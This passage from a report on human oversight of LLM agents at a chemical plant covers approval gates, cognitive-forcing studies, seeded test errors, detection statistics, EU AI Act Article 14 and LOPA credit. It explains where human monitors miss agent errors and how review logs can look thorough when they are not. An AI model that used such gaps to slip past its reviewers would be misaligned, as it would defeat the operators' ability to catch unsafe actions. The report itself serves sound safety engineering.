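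*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds two reasons to send an action to a person: the action is of a new kind, or the agent has low confidence in it. Huang and Zhou point out that each extra rule makes the sorting more accurate but gives engineers more to maintain. With only a few broad categories, the software will block or delay many harmless actions. Errors in the lowest tier get little attention, so someone should review a random sample of the daily list in full.

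### Approving a plan instead of each step

The plant can also combine related recommendations. Instead of asking about the pump repeatedly, the agent could submit one plan to test the standby pump, cut the feed, replace the bearing on day 3, and then restore the feed. Mitchell and colleagues include this kind of batch review among their proposed aids because the reviewer can judge related actions together. Similarly, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some worked out a plan with the agent before it started, which can prevent mistakes they would otherwise have to find later.

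Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four ways of supervising agents that operate websites, with 48 participants. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success in stopping such actions to the same extent once they became visible. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that a decision was needed.

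Approving a plan should therefore lead to fewer bad steps, but the plant still needs checks during the work. For the pump, the planner could approve the whole plan on day 0 and the control room could make a final check before stopping the duty pump, instead of people answering a long series of prompts.

A reviewer can also approve a bad step because the rest of the plan is good. If the agent's plan included both replacing the bearing and raising the alarm limit, a planner who wanted the bearing replaced might approve both. The reviewer should be able to reject individual steps, and any step that requires management of change should still go through that process.

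### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

Designers use cognitive forcing to try to keep reviewers from anchoring on the agent's diagnosis. It makes people think about a problem before they can accept an answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested forcing designs with 199 online participants. Each person looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they clicked a button to see the advice, made a choice before seeing it and could then revise, or waited 30 seconds for it to appear.

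| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the advice was wrong, but people who never saw any advice still did much better on the same questions. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the averages, accuracy appears to have fallen from about 72% to 67% when the advice was right. A plant might accept that trade-off if a wrong approval does far more harm than a needless rejection.

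The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that recording a judgement works better than waiting. Recording is still useful because an engineer can later compare what the operator thought before and after she saw the advice. The plant shouldn't choose a design by asking reviewers which they like, because people who trusted the AI more, or were keener to use it, did worse when it was wrong.

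Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed particularly with participants who don't enjoy demanding mental work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research into reliance on AI, lists cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects, but finds mixed results for interventions overall.

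Taking a minute to write down a first opinion does almost no harm when the decision is about a bearing replacement. During an alarm flood, the delay may outweigh the benefit, so the screen should omit the question.

### Explanations that a reviewer can check

More explanation does not necessarily make reviewers better at finding errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer law school entrance test questions, with about 100 people in each condition. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People reached 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation.

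Explanations brought no significant gain on any of the three tasks, even when an expert wrote them. On the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining only the recommended answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong. Showing evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure made people agree with its uncertain answers less often, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. This is modest support for showing contrary evidence.

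*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports a case where explanations did help. Participants had to find the one true exit of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested an exit that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. On the largest mazes, the highlighted route led people to accept fewer wrong exits. On smaller mazes, which people could solve themselves with less effort, it made no clear difference.

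Every wrong route passed through a wall, so participants who saw the route as a highlighted line could see the mistake. Others read the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). Following the list took too much work, so they accepted about as many wrong exits as people with no explanation.

In a follow-up with 15 people, routes changed colour after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. This result has limited practical use, because software that can mark the crossing has already found the error and could reject the answer itself. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Plant operators have more at stake, which is a reason to expect more effort from them.

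An LLM agent's written reasoning is more like the list of directions than the highlighted route. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners told interviewers that they skipped or gave up on their agents' displayed reasoning because it was too long or took too much attention. A better display may not be enough. Hossain and colleagues report, citing *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), that one design helped people find errors in an agent's activity faster but also gave them false confidence.

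The maze results suggest that a plant should chart the agent's claim next to a fact that could contradict it. An operator can't easily check a sentence stating that cooling-water flow is at 95%. If a chart shows the outlet temperature that a 95% flow would produce and the measured temperature nearly 4 °C above it, the operator can see the conflict at a glance.

### When a human reviewer improves the result

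*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary), but worse by 0.23 than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Displaying the AI's explanations or confidence made no significant difference to either comparison.

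The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but adding a person made the result worse by 0.54 where the AI was better. One of the included experiments used the same design for several tasks, and in two of them the AI was right 73% of the time. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They recognised 55% of fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

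The plant should therefore send each recommendation to somebody who knows more about it than the agent does. The operator is a good reviewer for the feed cut, but a vibration specialist is a better one for the bearing diagnosis. However, the averages don't justify removing the reviewer, because the experiments mostly scored all answers together, while an approval gate exists to catch the few errors that would do serious damage. The results also varied widely between experiments.

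### An independent check and a second reviewer

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists an independent basis for judgement among the requirements for overseeing a running agent. For the feed cut, this could be the outlet temperature, which doesn't depend on the flow meter, or a gauge that a field operator reads at the pump.

The screen should name the check to make, because people who look for evidence on their own often choose the wrong kind. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising a coding agent ran tests and inspected its output, but none produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer could look up figures in a financial brief that contained one wrong number. With one lookup it found the error about a third of the time, and with nine it found it every time. It always saw the mistake when it checked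 the right line, so every miss came from checking other lines.

A field check takes an operator perhaps five minutes and brings them close to the equipment. If every recommendation required one, operators would soon start reporting readings they hadn't taken. It makes sense to reserve field checks for the serious tier and for cases where instruments disagree.

A second reviewer costs more. To keep her from relying on the first reviewer's signature, the software should send the request to both reviewers at the same time and hide each decision until both are in. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists second opinions among the methods with positive effects, but that is weak evidence that a second reviewer would help in a plant. In Skitka's flight task, pairs did no better than individuals, though the pairs shared a screen and didn't work independently.

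If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors and fail independently, together they catch 1 − 0.3², or 91%. But suppose 20% of errors are undetectable on the screen they both use, and each reviewer independently catches 87.5% of the rest. Each still catches 70% overall, but together they catch only 0.8 × (1 − 0.125²), or about 79%. Giving the second reviewer different evidence may therefore matter as much as hiding the first reviewer's decision.

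Two reviewers also reject more good advice than one. If each wrongly rejects 5% of good recommendations and either can block a recommendation alone, the plant loses nearly 10% of the good ones.

### A review screen for the feed cut

Suppose the cooling-water flow meter has drifted again. It reads 95% of normal, but the real flow is 70%. The agent recommends cutting the feed by 8%. All the figures below are illustrative.

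The operator first sees the trends for reactor temperature, cooling-valve position, cooling-water flow and outlet temperature, without the agent's recommendation. She enters what she thinks is wrong and what she would do, or answers "unsure". The screen then shows the agent's exact proposal, which is to lower the feed setpoint from 10.0 to 9.2 tonnes per hour.

Below it, the screen compares the possible responses. Engineers drew up this list from the plant's procedures, so it includes the standby pump even though the agent didn't mention it.

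| Response | Peak temperature if flow is 95% | Peak temperature if flow is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 105 °C | SIS trips at 110 °C |
| Cut feed by 8% | 100 °C | 108 °C |
| Start standby pump | 91 °C | 91 °C |

The second column appears because the software has found a conflict. It displays the message "Flow meter reads 95%. Outlet temperature suggests 70%. One of these is wrong." It doesn't identify which, since the thermometer could be the faulty instrument. The operator can open both trends from that line. She asks a field operator to read the gauge at the pump, and the approve button stays inactive until she enters the result. If the reactor is warming by half a degree a minute, it will warm by 2.5 °C during the five-minute check.

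The gauge confirms that the flow is low. She rejects the feed cut as too small on its own and starts the standby pump.

Much of this layout follows the principles behind the best-performing screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues: quoting the original restriction, showing the exact action, stating the combined consequence, and linking every claim to its evidence. People who used that screen answered 82% of questions about the request correctly, compared with 57% for those who saw a short description. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers, and propose testing whether people would notice one.

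The operator also needs options for when she is unsure. "Hold" and "escalate" should take no more clicks than "approve", and any requirement to give a reason should apply to every choice. Because the fault continues to develop during a hold, the screen can show how long she has, for example "Hold for 10 minutes: reactor reaches 97 °C". The software never treats silence as approval, and it calls the shift supervisor when the time runs out.

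Easy escalation can overload the person who receives the extra work. In simulations by Turan, sending too many actions to a tiring reviewer reduced safety. Similarly, a supervisor who receives every doubtful feed cut might start approving them without checking. The whole review takes about eight minutes, so an operator who spent all 384 available minutes of the shift on reviews could do only 48. The plant can therefore use this screen only after it has filtered out the minor recommendations.

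### Putting known errors in the queue

A plant can measure its reviewers' detection rate by placing recommendations known to be wrong in the queue and recording how reviewers respond. Anthropic ran similar seeded tests with dangerous coding commands.

Airports have tested screeners with fake threats for more than twenty years. Threat image projection software inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into the X-ray images of real bags. After the screener responds, the software shows a message that the item was a test, and the screener looks at the real bag again. Nuclear operators practise on simulated abnormal events when they requalify. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites this as a precedent for testing people on errors that rarely occur naturally.

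*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes seeded tests for the people who review agents' work at AI companies, and finds that nobody has published one. Such a test would count the errors that get past both the software monitors and the human reviewers. A plant can do the same by inserting errors before the software checks. Suppose it inserts 40, the software stops 30, and the reviewers catch 6 of the remaining 10. The whole process caught 90%, but the reviewers caught only 60% of what reached them. If the plant had put all 40 into the reviewers' queue, their score would have included many easy errors that they never see in practice.

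A wrong recommendation planted as a test may cause harm if a reviewer approves it, unlike a test X-ray image of a gun. Where software carries out approved actions, engineers should register the test item's hash on a block list at the gateway before the item enters the queue. The gateway then blocks the action whatever the reviewer decides. If the registration fails, the test doesn't run. The maintenance system needs a similar block, or its nightly rule could release a test job and reserve a real bearing.

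Seeded tests are harder to run safely in a strictly advisory-only plant, because the operator enters the setpoint herself and no gateway can block it. The software can reveal the test when she presses "approve", but she may already have phoned a field operator. For control-room actions, the safest place for a seeded test is the training simulator. If the plant runs one live, a supervisor who knows about it should be in the room, and the software should withdraw the item as soon as the alarm rate rises or a real recommendation arrives for the same equipment.

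Testers must never falsify the plant's live measurements. A live test can still include a recommendation that names the wrong pump or relies on an old reading, because the operator can find the true information. A drifting flow meter should be tested in the simulator, since it requires false measurements. The message sent after each test should correct every false statement in the test recommendation. Otherwise, the operator may continue to believe, for example, that the standby pump is out of service.

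The best source of test items is probably the agent's own past mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests replaying near misses as well as inventing failures. Errors invented by an engineer may look different from the agent's, and reviewers could learn to recognise the invented ones. The items should also cover different kinds of error, since students using AutoCAMS who had seen an aid miss a fault were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis.

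### How many test items are enough

Suppose a reviewer's true miss rate is 10%. The chance that she catches 29 test items in a row is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. If she does catch all 29, the plant can therefore state with 95% confidence that her miss rate is below 10%. With 28 out of 28 the chance is 5.2%, just short of that standard. Stronger claims need many more items, all of them caught:

| Claimed miss rate | Items needed with no misses |
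|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |

A single miss raises the first requirement from 29 items to 46.

A test with 30 errors gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers catch 24 of them, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 92%. A comparison of two screens is even less precise. If reviewers catch 18 of 30 errors with the old screen and 24 of 30 with the new one, the measured improvement is 20 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 43, so the new screen may have made no difference.

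At one item a week, 29 items take nearly seven months. The plant could reach 29 sooner by combining the results of six operators, but a combined rate can hide one operator who misses most errors. The calculation also assumes that the items are independent. Twenty-nine versions of the same wrong pump number test only one skill, and if the first operator tells her colleagues about the item, their results hardly test whether they would have caught the error themselves. Operators will have good reason to warn each other if managers punish misses.

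Seeding errors also affects the detection rate being measured, because it makes errors more common and people find common errors more easily than rare ones. Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors between tests than during tests, although more frequent errors may also keep reviewers alert.

### Records and how they mislead

A reviewer can achieve a perfect detection rate by rejecting everything. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* therefore scores false alarms as well as misses, using a measure from signal detection theory:

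d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose one operator rejects 80% of wrong recommendations and 5% of good ones. Her d′ is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. A colleague rejects 90% of wrong recommendations but also 30% of good ones, so his d′ is 1.28 + 0.52, or 1.8. He catches more errors but is worse at telling wrong advice from right. To calculate d′, the plant also needs test items that it knows to be good.

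Other records cost less to collect, and each has its own weakness:

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by type of error | Reviewers notice wrong pump numbers but not old readings | Few items of each type; covers only errors that someone thought of |
| Decision time | Approvals too fast to include a check | Includes interruptions and daydreaming; an expert may be fast and right |
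| Edits | Reviewers correct values instead of accepting them | Changing 9.2 to 9.3 looks like scrutiny; edits also rise when the agent gets worse |
| False rejections | How much good advice the plant loses | Nobody can be sure what a rejected action would have done |
| Holds and escalations | Reviewers admit doubt | May show indecision, or a queue that is too long |
| Reviewer's confidence | Which cases feel uncertain | Can stay the same when detection falls |

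*Looks Fine to Me* found the last weakness. Its participants were about equally confident on every task, although their success in finding defects varied substantially. They also ran tests and inspected outputs before accepting faulty code, so their activity was misleading too. A log of the invented control room could mislead in the same way. It might record eight minutes per review, regular edits and a gauge reading for every feed cut, even if the readings came from someone who never went to the pump.

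## What laws and safety standards let a human approval count for

A plant that has measured how many errors its reviewers catch still has to decide how much protection to claim for their approval. Current AI guidance and law call for companies to keep people in control, but they set no minimum detection rate. Process safety engineers use failure rates, and their rules give human approval less credit than a manager might expect.

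### The December 2025 guidance on AI in OT

CISA published guidance in December 2025 with other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently and can give operators invented information. They conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT).

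The agencies treat passive and active systems differently. A passive system's recommendations can go through a plant's existing change process, such as management of change (MOC). With active systems, a problem can escalate before operators notice it, so the agencies advise plants to limit AI control without a human in the loop. They also want a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual operation.

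People remain responsible for functional safety, which in this guidance means physical safety. A plant therefore has to add the agent's possible failures to its safety procedures. For the invented reactor, those failures would include giving a confident wrong diagnosis and ceasing to respond during an upset.

The agencies don't define a "safety decision". Suppose the agent recommends raising the reactor's alarm limit. If an engineer studies the alarm history before deciding, the agent has only advised him. But if he approves the change because the screen shows "passed", the LLM has in effect made the decision, even though his name is on the form. Adding an approve button is therefore not enough to follow the agencies' advice.

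The guidance is voluntary and does not change existing law, so a US plant that ignores it must still follow the federal rule on hazardous chemicals.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's article on human oversight covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (usually the supplier) must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe stop.

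The article also requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system, a tendency called automation bias. This applies particularly to systems that give information or recommendations for people to act on, as an advisory-only agent does.

Knowing that a system can be wrong is probably weak protection on its own. The students in Skitka's flight simulation knew that their aid could be wrong, and most still followed some of its wrong instructions. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch, but it does require oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A regulator could therefore argue that one person reviewing 200 recommendations per shift isn't providing effective oversight.

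Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that responsibility for automation bias is also unevenly divided between providers and deployers. The provider of an agent can put a warning on the screen and explain the agent's limits in the manual, but the plant, as deployer, decides how many recommendations each operator reviews and whether she has time to check a gauge.

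Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. It requires two people to separately confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces.

### Which industrial systems are high-risk

An industrial AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product covered by listed EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. These products include pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. The system can also be a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in road traffic or critical digital infrastructure.

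The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarifies what a safety component is. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation or convenience don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health, safety or property.

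The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these tests, but they are not binding and predate the amendment. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples, including these:

| AI system | Draft view | Main reason or role |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor for drinking water | High-risk | Meets the definition of a safety component |
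| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown | High-risk | Supports critical functions |
| Maintenance predictions for a gas pipeline | Not high-risk | Existing safety systems work independently |
| Outage warnings to a grid control centre | Not high-risk | One precaution among several; doesn't act by itself |
| Patrol robot in a heating plant | Not high-risk | Can detect problems but not intervene |

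The examples are hard to reconcile. The second and fourth systems both advise people who run an electricity grid, but only one is high-risk. The draft's section on regulated products lists detecting worn parts as a safety function if their failure may cause harm, yet the pipeline tool does similar work and isn't high-risk. A supplier whose agent monitors cooling-pump bearings in a power station could find support in the draft for classifying it as high-risk or as not high-risk.

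According to a legal summary published by Mondaq, the draft states that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a supplier can't avoid the category by adding a human approval step. The law firm Arthur Cox says the draft assesses complex and agentic systems as a whole.

Under the European Commission draft, a provider also can't rely on a disclaimer that excludes high-risk uses if its sales material promotes them. A waterworks that turns a general-purpose agent into a safety component can take on a provider's duties.

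Chemical production isn't on the list of infrastructure sectors, so the invented agent would probably be high-risk only as a safety component of a regulated product, such as the reactor's pressure equipment. Because the agent runs on a business server and reads exported data, it may not be part of any such product. It could then fall outside Article 14, even though the reactor is far more dangerous than many systems that the article covers.

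The European Union has also postponed the dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including water, gas, heating and electricity | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 14. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

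Systems on the market or in service before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Replacing an agent's language model might count as a significant change, since it can alter every recommendation the agent makes, but the amendment doesn't address that case.

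### Layer of protection analysis

Engineers often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often a hazardous event will happen. They multiply the yearly frequency of an initiating event, such as a cooling failure, by each independent protection layer's probability of failing when needed. If the result exceeds the company's target, they add a layer or make an existing one more reliable.

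The main standard for an SIS in the process industries is IEC 61511. Part 3 of the 2016 edition describes LOPA in an informative annex, so the method is guidance, not a requirement (IEC, 2016). LOPA became more prominent in Britain after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, where a storage tank had overflowed. According to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, a task group then suggested LOPA as a more consistent way to decide how reliable a tank's protection must be.

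The same arithmetic applies to an approval gate. Suppose the invented agent makes 2 hazardous wrong recommendations a year, every one that passes the gate leads to a demand on the SIS, and the SIS fails on 1% of demands.

| Share of wrong recommendations the gate misses | Calculation | Hazardous events per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no credit for the gate) | 2 × 1 × 0.01 | 0.02 | 50 years |
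| 50% | 2 × 0.5 × 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| 10% | 2 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.002 | 500 years |

The SIS reduces the frequency by a factor of 100, and the gate by a factor of 2 or 10. If the company's target were one event in 1,000 years, even the better gate would not meet it. Software checks that cut wrong recommendations from 2 a year to 0.2 would reduce the frequency as much as a reviewer who misses only 10% of them.

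The multiplication is valid only if a wrong recommendation doesn't also weaken the SIS. An agent could weaken it by recommending less frequent tests. The average probability that an SIS fails on demand is roughly its rate of hidden failures, times the interval between tests, divided by two. With 0.02 hidden failures a year and a yearly test, that is 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 1%. If a planner approves a test every two years instead, which may look like an ordinary scheduling request, the probability rises to 2% and every event frequency in the table doubles.

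### When engineers credit a human response

In LOPA, the human layer is usually an operator who responds to an alarm. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* lists conditions from industry guidance for crediting that response. An approval gate meets some of these conditions more easily than others.

| Condition | Operator responding to an alarm | Reviewer at the approval gate |
|---|---|---|
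| Independence | Is not the person who caused the event | May depend on the agent's evidence |
| Clear signal | The alarm shows that something is wrong | A wrong recommendation can look like a right one |
| Enough time | Can finish before the hazard develops | Often has days for a repair, but minutes for a feed change |
| Procedure and training | Has written steps and practice | The plant can provide both |
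| Validation | Evidence shows that operators detect the problem and act in time | Requires seeded tests |

The most important difference is that a high-temperature alarm alerts the operator to a problem, while a wrong recommendation arrives in the same format as the correct ones, so she first has to discover that it is wrong.

The plant can check the time condition with a calculation. Suppose the reactor's alarm sounds at 100 °C, the temperature rises by half a degree a minute, and the SIS trips at 110 °C. The operator has 20 minutes. If she needs 15 to notice the alarm, find the cause and start the standby pump, the plant may be able to credit her response. Recommendation (c) would raise the alarm limit to 103 °C and leave her only 14 minutes. The plant would lose a protection layer even though the alarm still worked and the SIS limit hadn't changed.

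The operator may also be busy. Process Improvement Institute (2011), a process safety consultancy, notes that people almost always have other tasks under way when an alarm sounds, and that nobody can predict what state the rest of the process will be in.

HSE gives a failure probability of 0.1 per demand as typical for operator action and 0.01 as the best case. According to *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, some practitioners give an alarm response no credit, while others claim that it reduces risk by more than a factor of ten, which is equivalent to at least the lowest grade of safety instrumented system (SIS).

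HSE's typical figure of 0.1 is for operator action in general, so a plant shouldn't simply reuse it for its approval gate. The plant needs seeded tests to show whether its reviewers miss no more than 10% of wrong recommendations. Without that evidence, the cautious choice is to give the gate no credit and rely on the other layers.

HSE also requires any supporting hardware or software, such as an alarm system, to have the integrity the claim calls for. If operators learned of a cooling failure only through the LLM agent, the agent would need that integrity too. That would be hard to demonstrate for software that can give different answers to the same question, and CISA warns that AI systems may not meet OT safety standards. The existing alarm should therefore stay in service and work without the agent.

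### A reviewer who depends on the agent's data

Process Improvement Institute (2026) gives an example from a plant that feeds liquid from spherical tanks to a vaporizer. The initiating event was an operator's failure to use the level indication to switch tanks in time. The analysts gave no credit to the level indication and its low-level alarm because they were part of the cause. They listed a separate alarm, driven by the SIS level transmitter, as a possible human layer because operators would have more than 60 minutes to respond.

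The drifting flow meter creates the same problem at the reactor. If an operator checks the agent's feed cut against that meter, her check isn't independent, even though someone else configured the agent.

Suppose bad data cause 0.8 of the 2 wrong recommendations each year, and the reviewer misses all of these because she sees the same data. She also misses 10% of the other 1.2, or 0.12 a year. In total, she approves 0.92 wrong recommendations a year, a miss rate of 46%. With the SIS, the plant can expect 0.0092 hazardous events a year, close to the result for a gate that misses half. A test that left out errors caused by bad data would have measured a miss rate of 10%.

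Plants can make these checks more independent by following CISA's advice to train staff to validate AI output with other sensors or their own senses.

The plant also can't count the same operator twice by claiming a tenfold risk reduction for her review and another tenfold reduction for her response to an alarm. Suppose she approves a wrong feed increase, and the high-temperature alarm sounds ten minutes later. Her approval helped cause the event, so her response to the alarm doesn't meet the independence condition. She may also still believe the diagnosis that led her to approve the increase, and waste time looking for another explanation for the alarm.

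With both credits, the calculation would give 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.0002 events a year. With only one, it gives 0.002, ten times as many. To claim both credits, the plant needs a different person, with separate information, to respond to the alarm.

### Who is responsible for a wrong approval

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people are largely unable to do what these policies expect, and that the policies can then make a flawed system look acceptable because officials can point to the person supervising it. He wants institutions to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm.

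His subject is public administration, where an algorithm might help decide who receives a benefit. A hazardous plant, by contrast, has physical protection that doesn't depend on the reviewer, but the same reasoning can appear there. A manager might accept an agent with a high error rate because "the operator checks everything", without asking how many errors she catches. LOPA provides a way to test that claim. If the agent is acceptable only when the gate misses at most 10% of errors, and nobody has measured the miss rate, the plant has no basis for approving the agent.

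*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of a complex automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. After an accident, an operator who had only limited control over what happened can absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost coolant, while a control-room light suggested the valve had closed. The light showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close. Much of the blame fell on the operators, though the information in the control room was misleading.

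An investigation at the invented reactor could go the same way. The log would record that the operator opened the flow trend, saw a nearly normal reading and approved the feed cut, but it might not record that maintenance staff had known for months that the meter drifted, or that she had 40 other recommendations waiting. A finding of "Operator approved incorrect action" would be accurate but wouldn't help prevent the next accident.

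Supporters of human approval can reply that removing the named reviewer would make accountability worse. If no one approves an action, the plant, the agent's supplier and the language model's developer can each blame the others. When the invented plant released the bearing job automatically, for example, no planner had to answer for it. CISA also recommends clearly assigned roles to avoid confusion over responsibility after an incident.

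This reply is convincing only if the reviewer can refuse in practice. The AI Act partly supports this for high-risk systems. According to Compliance Kit's practitioner's guide, *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, overseers must be able to disregard the system's output, and deployers must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But an operator with formal authority may still be unable to use it, for example if her supervisor criticises every rejection or the queue leaves her one minute per recommendation.

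Elish's concern and the case for a named reviewer are compatible if the plant also names the people who control the conditions of the review. The operator can be held responsible for ignoring a clear conflict between two instruments. An instrument engineer should be held responsible for a meter left in service after staff reported the drift, and a manager for the number of recommendations per shift. The plant can record these responsibilities before the agent goes into service, so that they are settled before any accident.

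## Where plants keep approval and where they let software act

An approval gate takes reviewers' time and may earn no credit in a layer of protection analysis, so a plant has to decide which actions are worth reviewing. In the best-documented deployments, products built on language models mostly advise operators. The software that changes setpoints without approval is numerical control software trained for one process.

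### Advice in refinery control rooms

Honeywell, a maker of control systems, launched Experion Operations Assistant in March 2026 (Honeywell, 2026). It uses language models to analyse a site's data and warn operators of developing problems. The operators decide how to respond. Chevron and TotalEnergies took part in pilots. Honeywell reports that the warnings came an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would have sounded.

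Chevron's project aimed to search past alarms for the operator actions that had returned the process to normal, according to Digital Refining's *Honeywell and Chevron collaborate on AI-assisted solutions for refining processes*. Honeywell's launch announcement gives no separate results for the Chevron project. More is known about the TotalEnergies pilot because TotalEnergies' own engineers have described it.

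That pilot began in October 2024 on a delayed coker at the Port Arthur refinery in Texas. A delayed coker heats heavy oil residue until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. A dip in steam pressure can trip a compressor and shut the unit down. With enough warning, operators can cut the steam to less important equipment first. Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) reports that the software predicted five pressure dips, an average of 12 minutes ahead, and that TotalEnergies would like 15 to 25 minutes.

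Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 the warnings came 10 to 18 minutes ahead and operators had acted on at least two of them. The pilot shows that a warning can arrive in time to be useful, but its reliability can't be judged from these articles because neither gives the number of false alerts or missed dips.

A TotalEnergies refinery dropped a model that predicted the level in its coke drums with 75% accuracy, because the decision to switch drums also depends on conditions outside the model. The refinery's engineer considers another model promising, which helps time the removal of coke from heater tubes and is also about 75% accurate. Coke removal is needed about once a month, which probably leaves more time to correct a wrong prediction.

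The refinery also tested alarm guidance for more than 300 measurement points. AI models generated the advice offline from past alarms, earlier responses and engineering drawings, and TotalEnergies experts approved it before operators used it. This moves much of the review out of the control room, to people who have time for it. The operator still has to judge whether advice approved months ago fits current conditions, such as when the standby pump is out of service.

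Advisory software can produce savings even when people carry out every change. The chemical company Evonik Oxeno gives operators recommendations from a numerical model, not an LLM, on a dashboard for one of its distillation processes. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after the company introduced the dashboard in late 2024. The company's own researchers compared steam use before and after the introduction, so other changes may have contributed. Evonik is now developing a way to transfer the results to its control systems automatically.

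Honeywell is moving in the same direction. In June 2026 it announced Experion Cognition, which includes Operations Assistant but also makes automated decisions. The announcement followed a live trial, which Honeywell (2026) calls a proof of concept, at the Borouge petrochemical complex in Ruwais, United Arab Emirates. The efficiency gain of up to 20% in *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) is potential, not measured. Neither announcement lists the actions the software took without approval. Honeywell also promotes the product as a way for less experienced operators to run plants and for each operator to take on more. Both changes could leave fewer people able to notice when the software is wrong.

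### The adoption study

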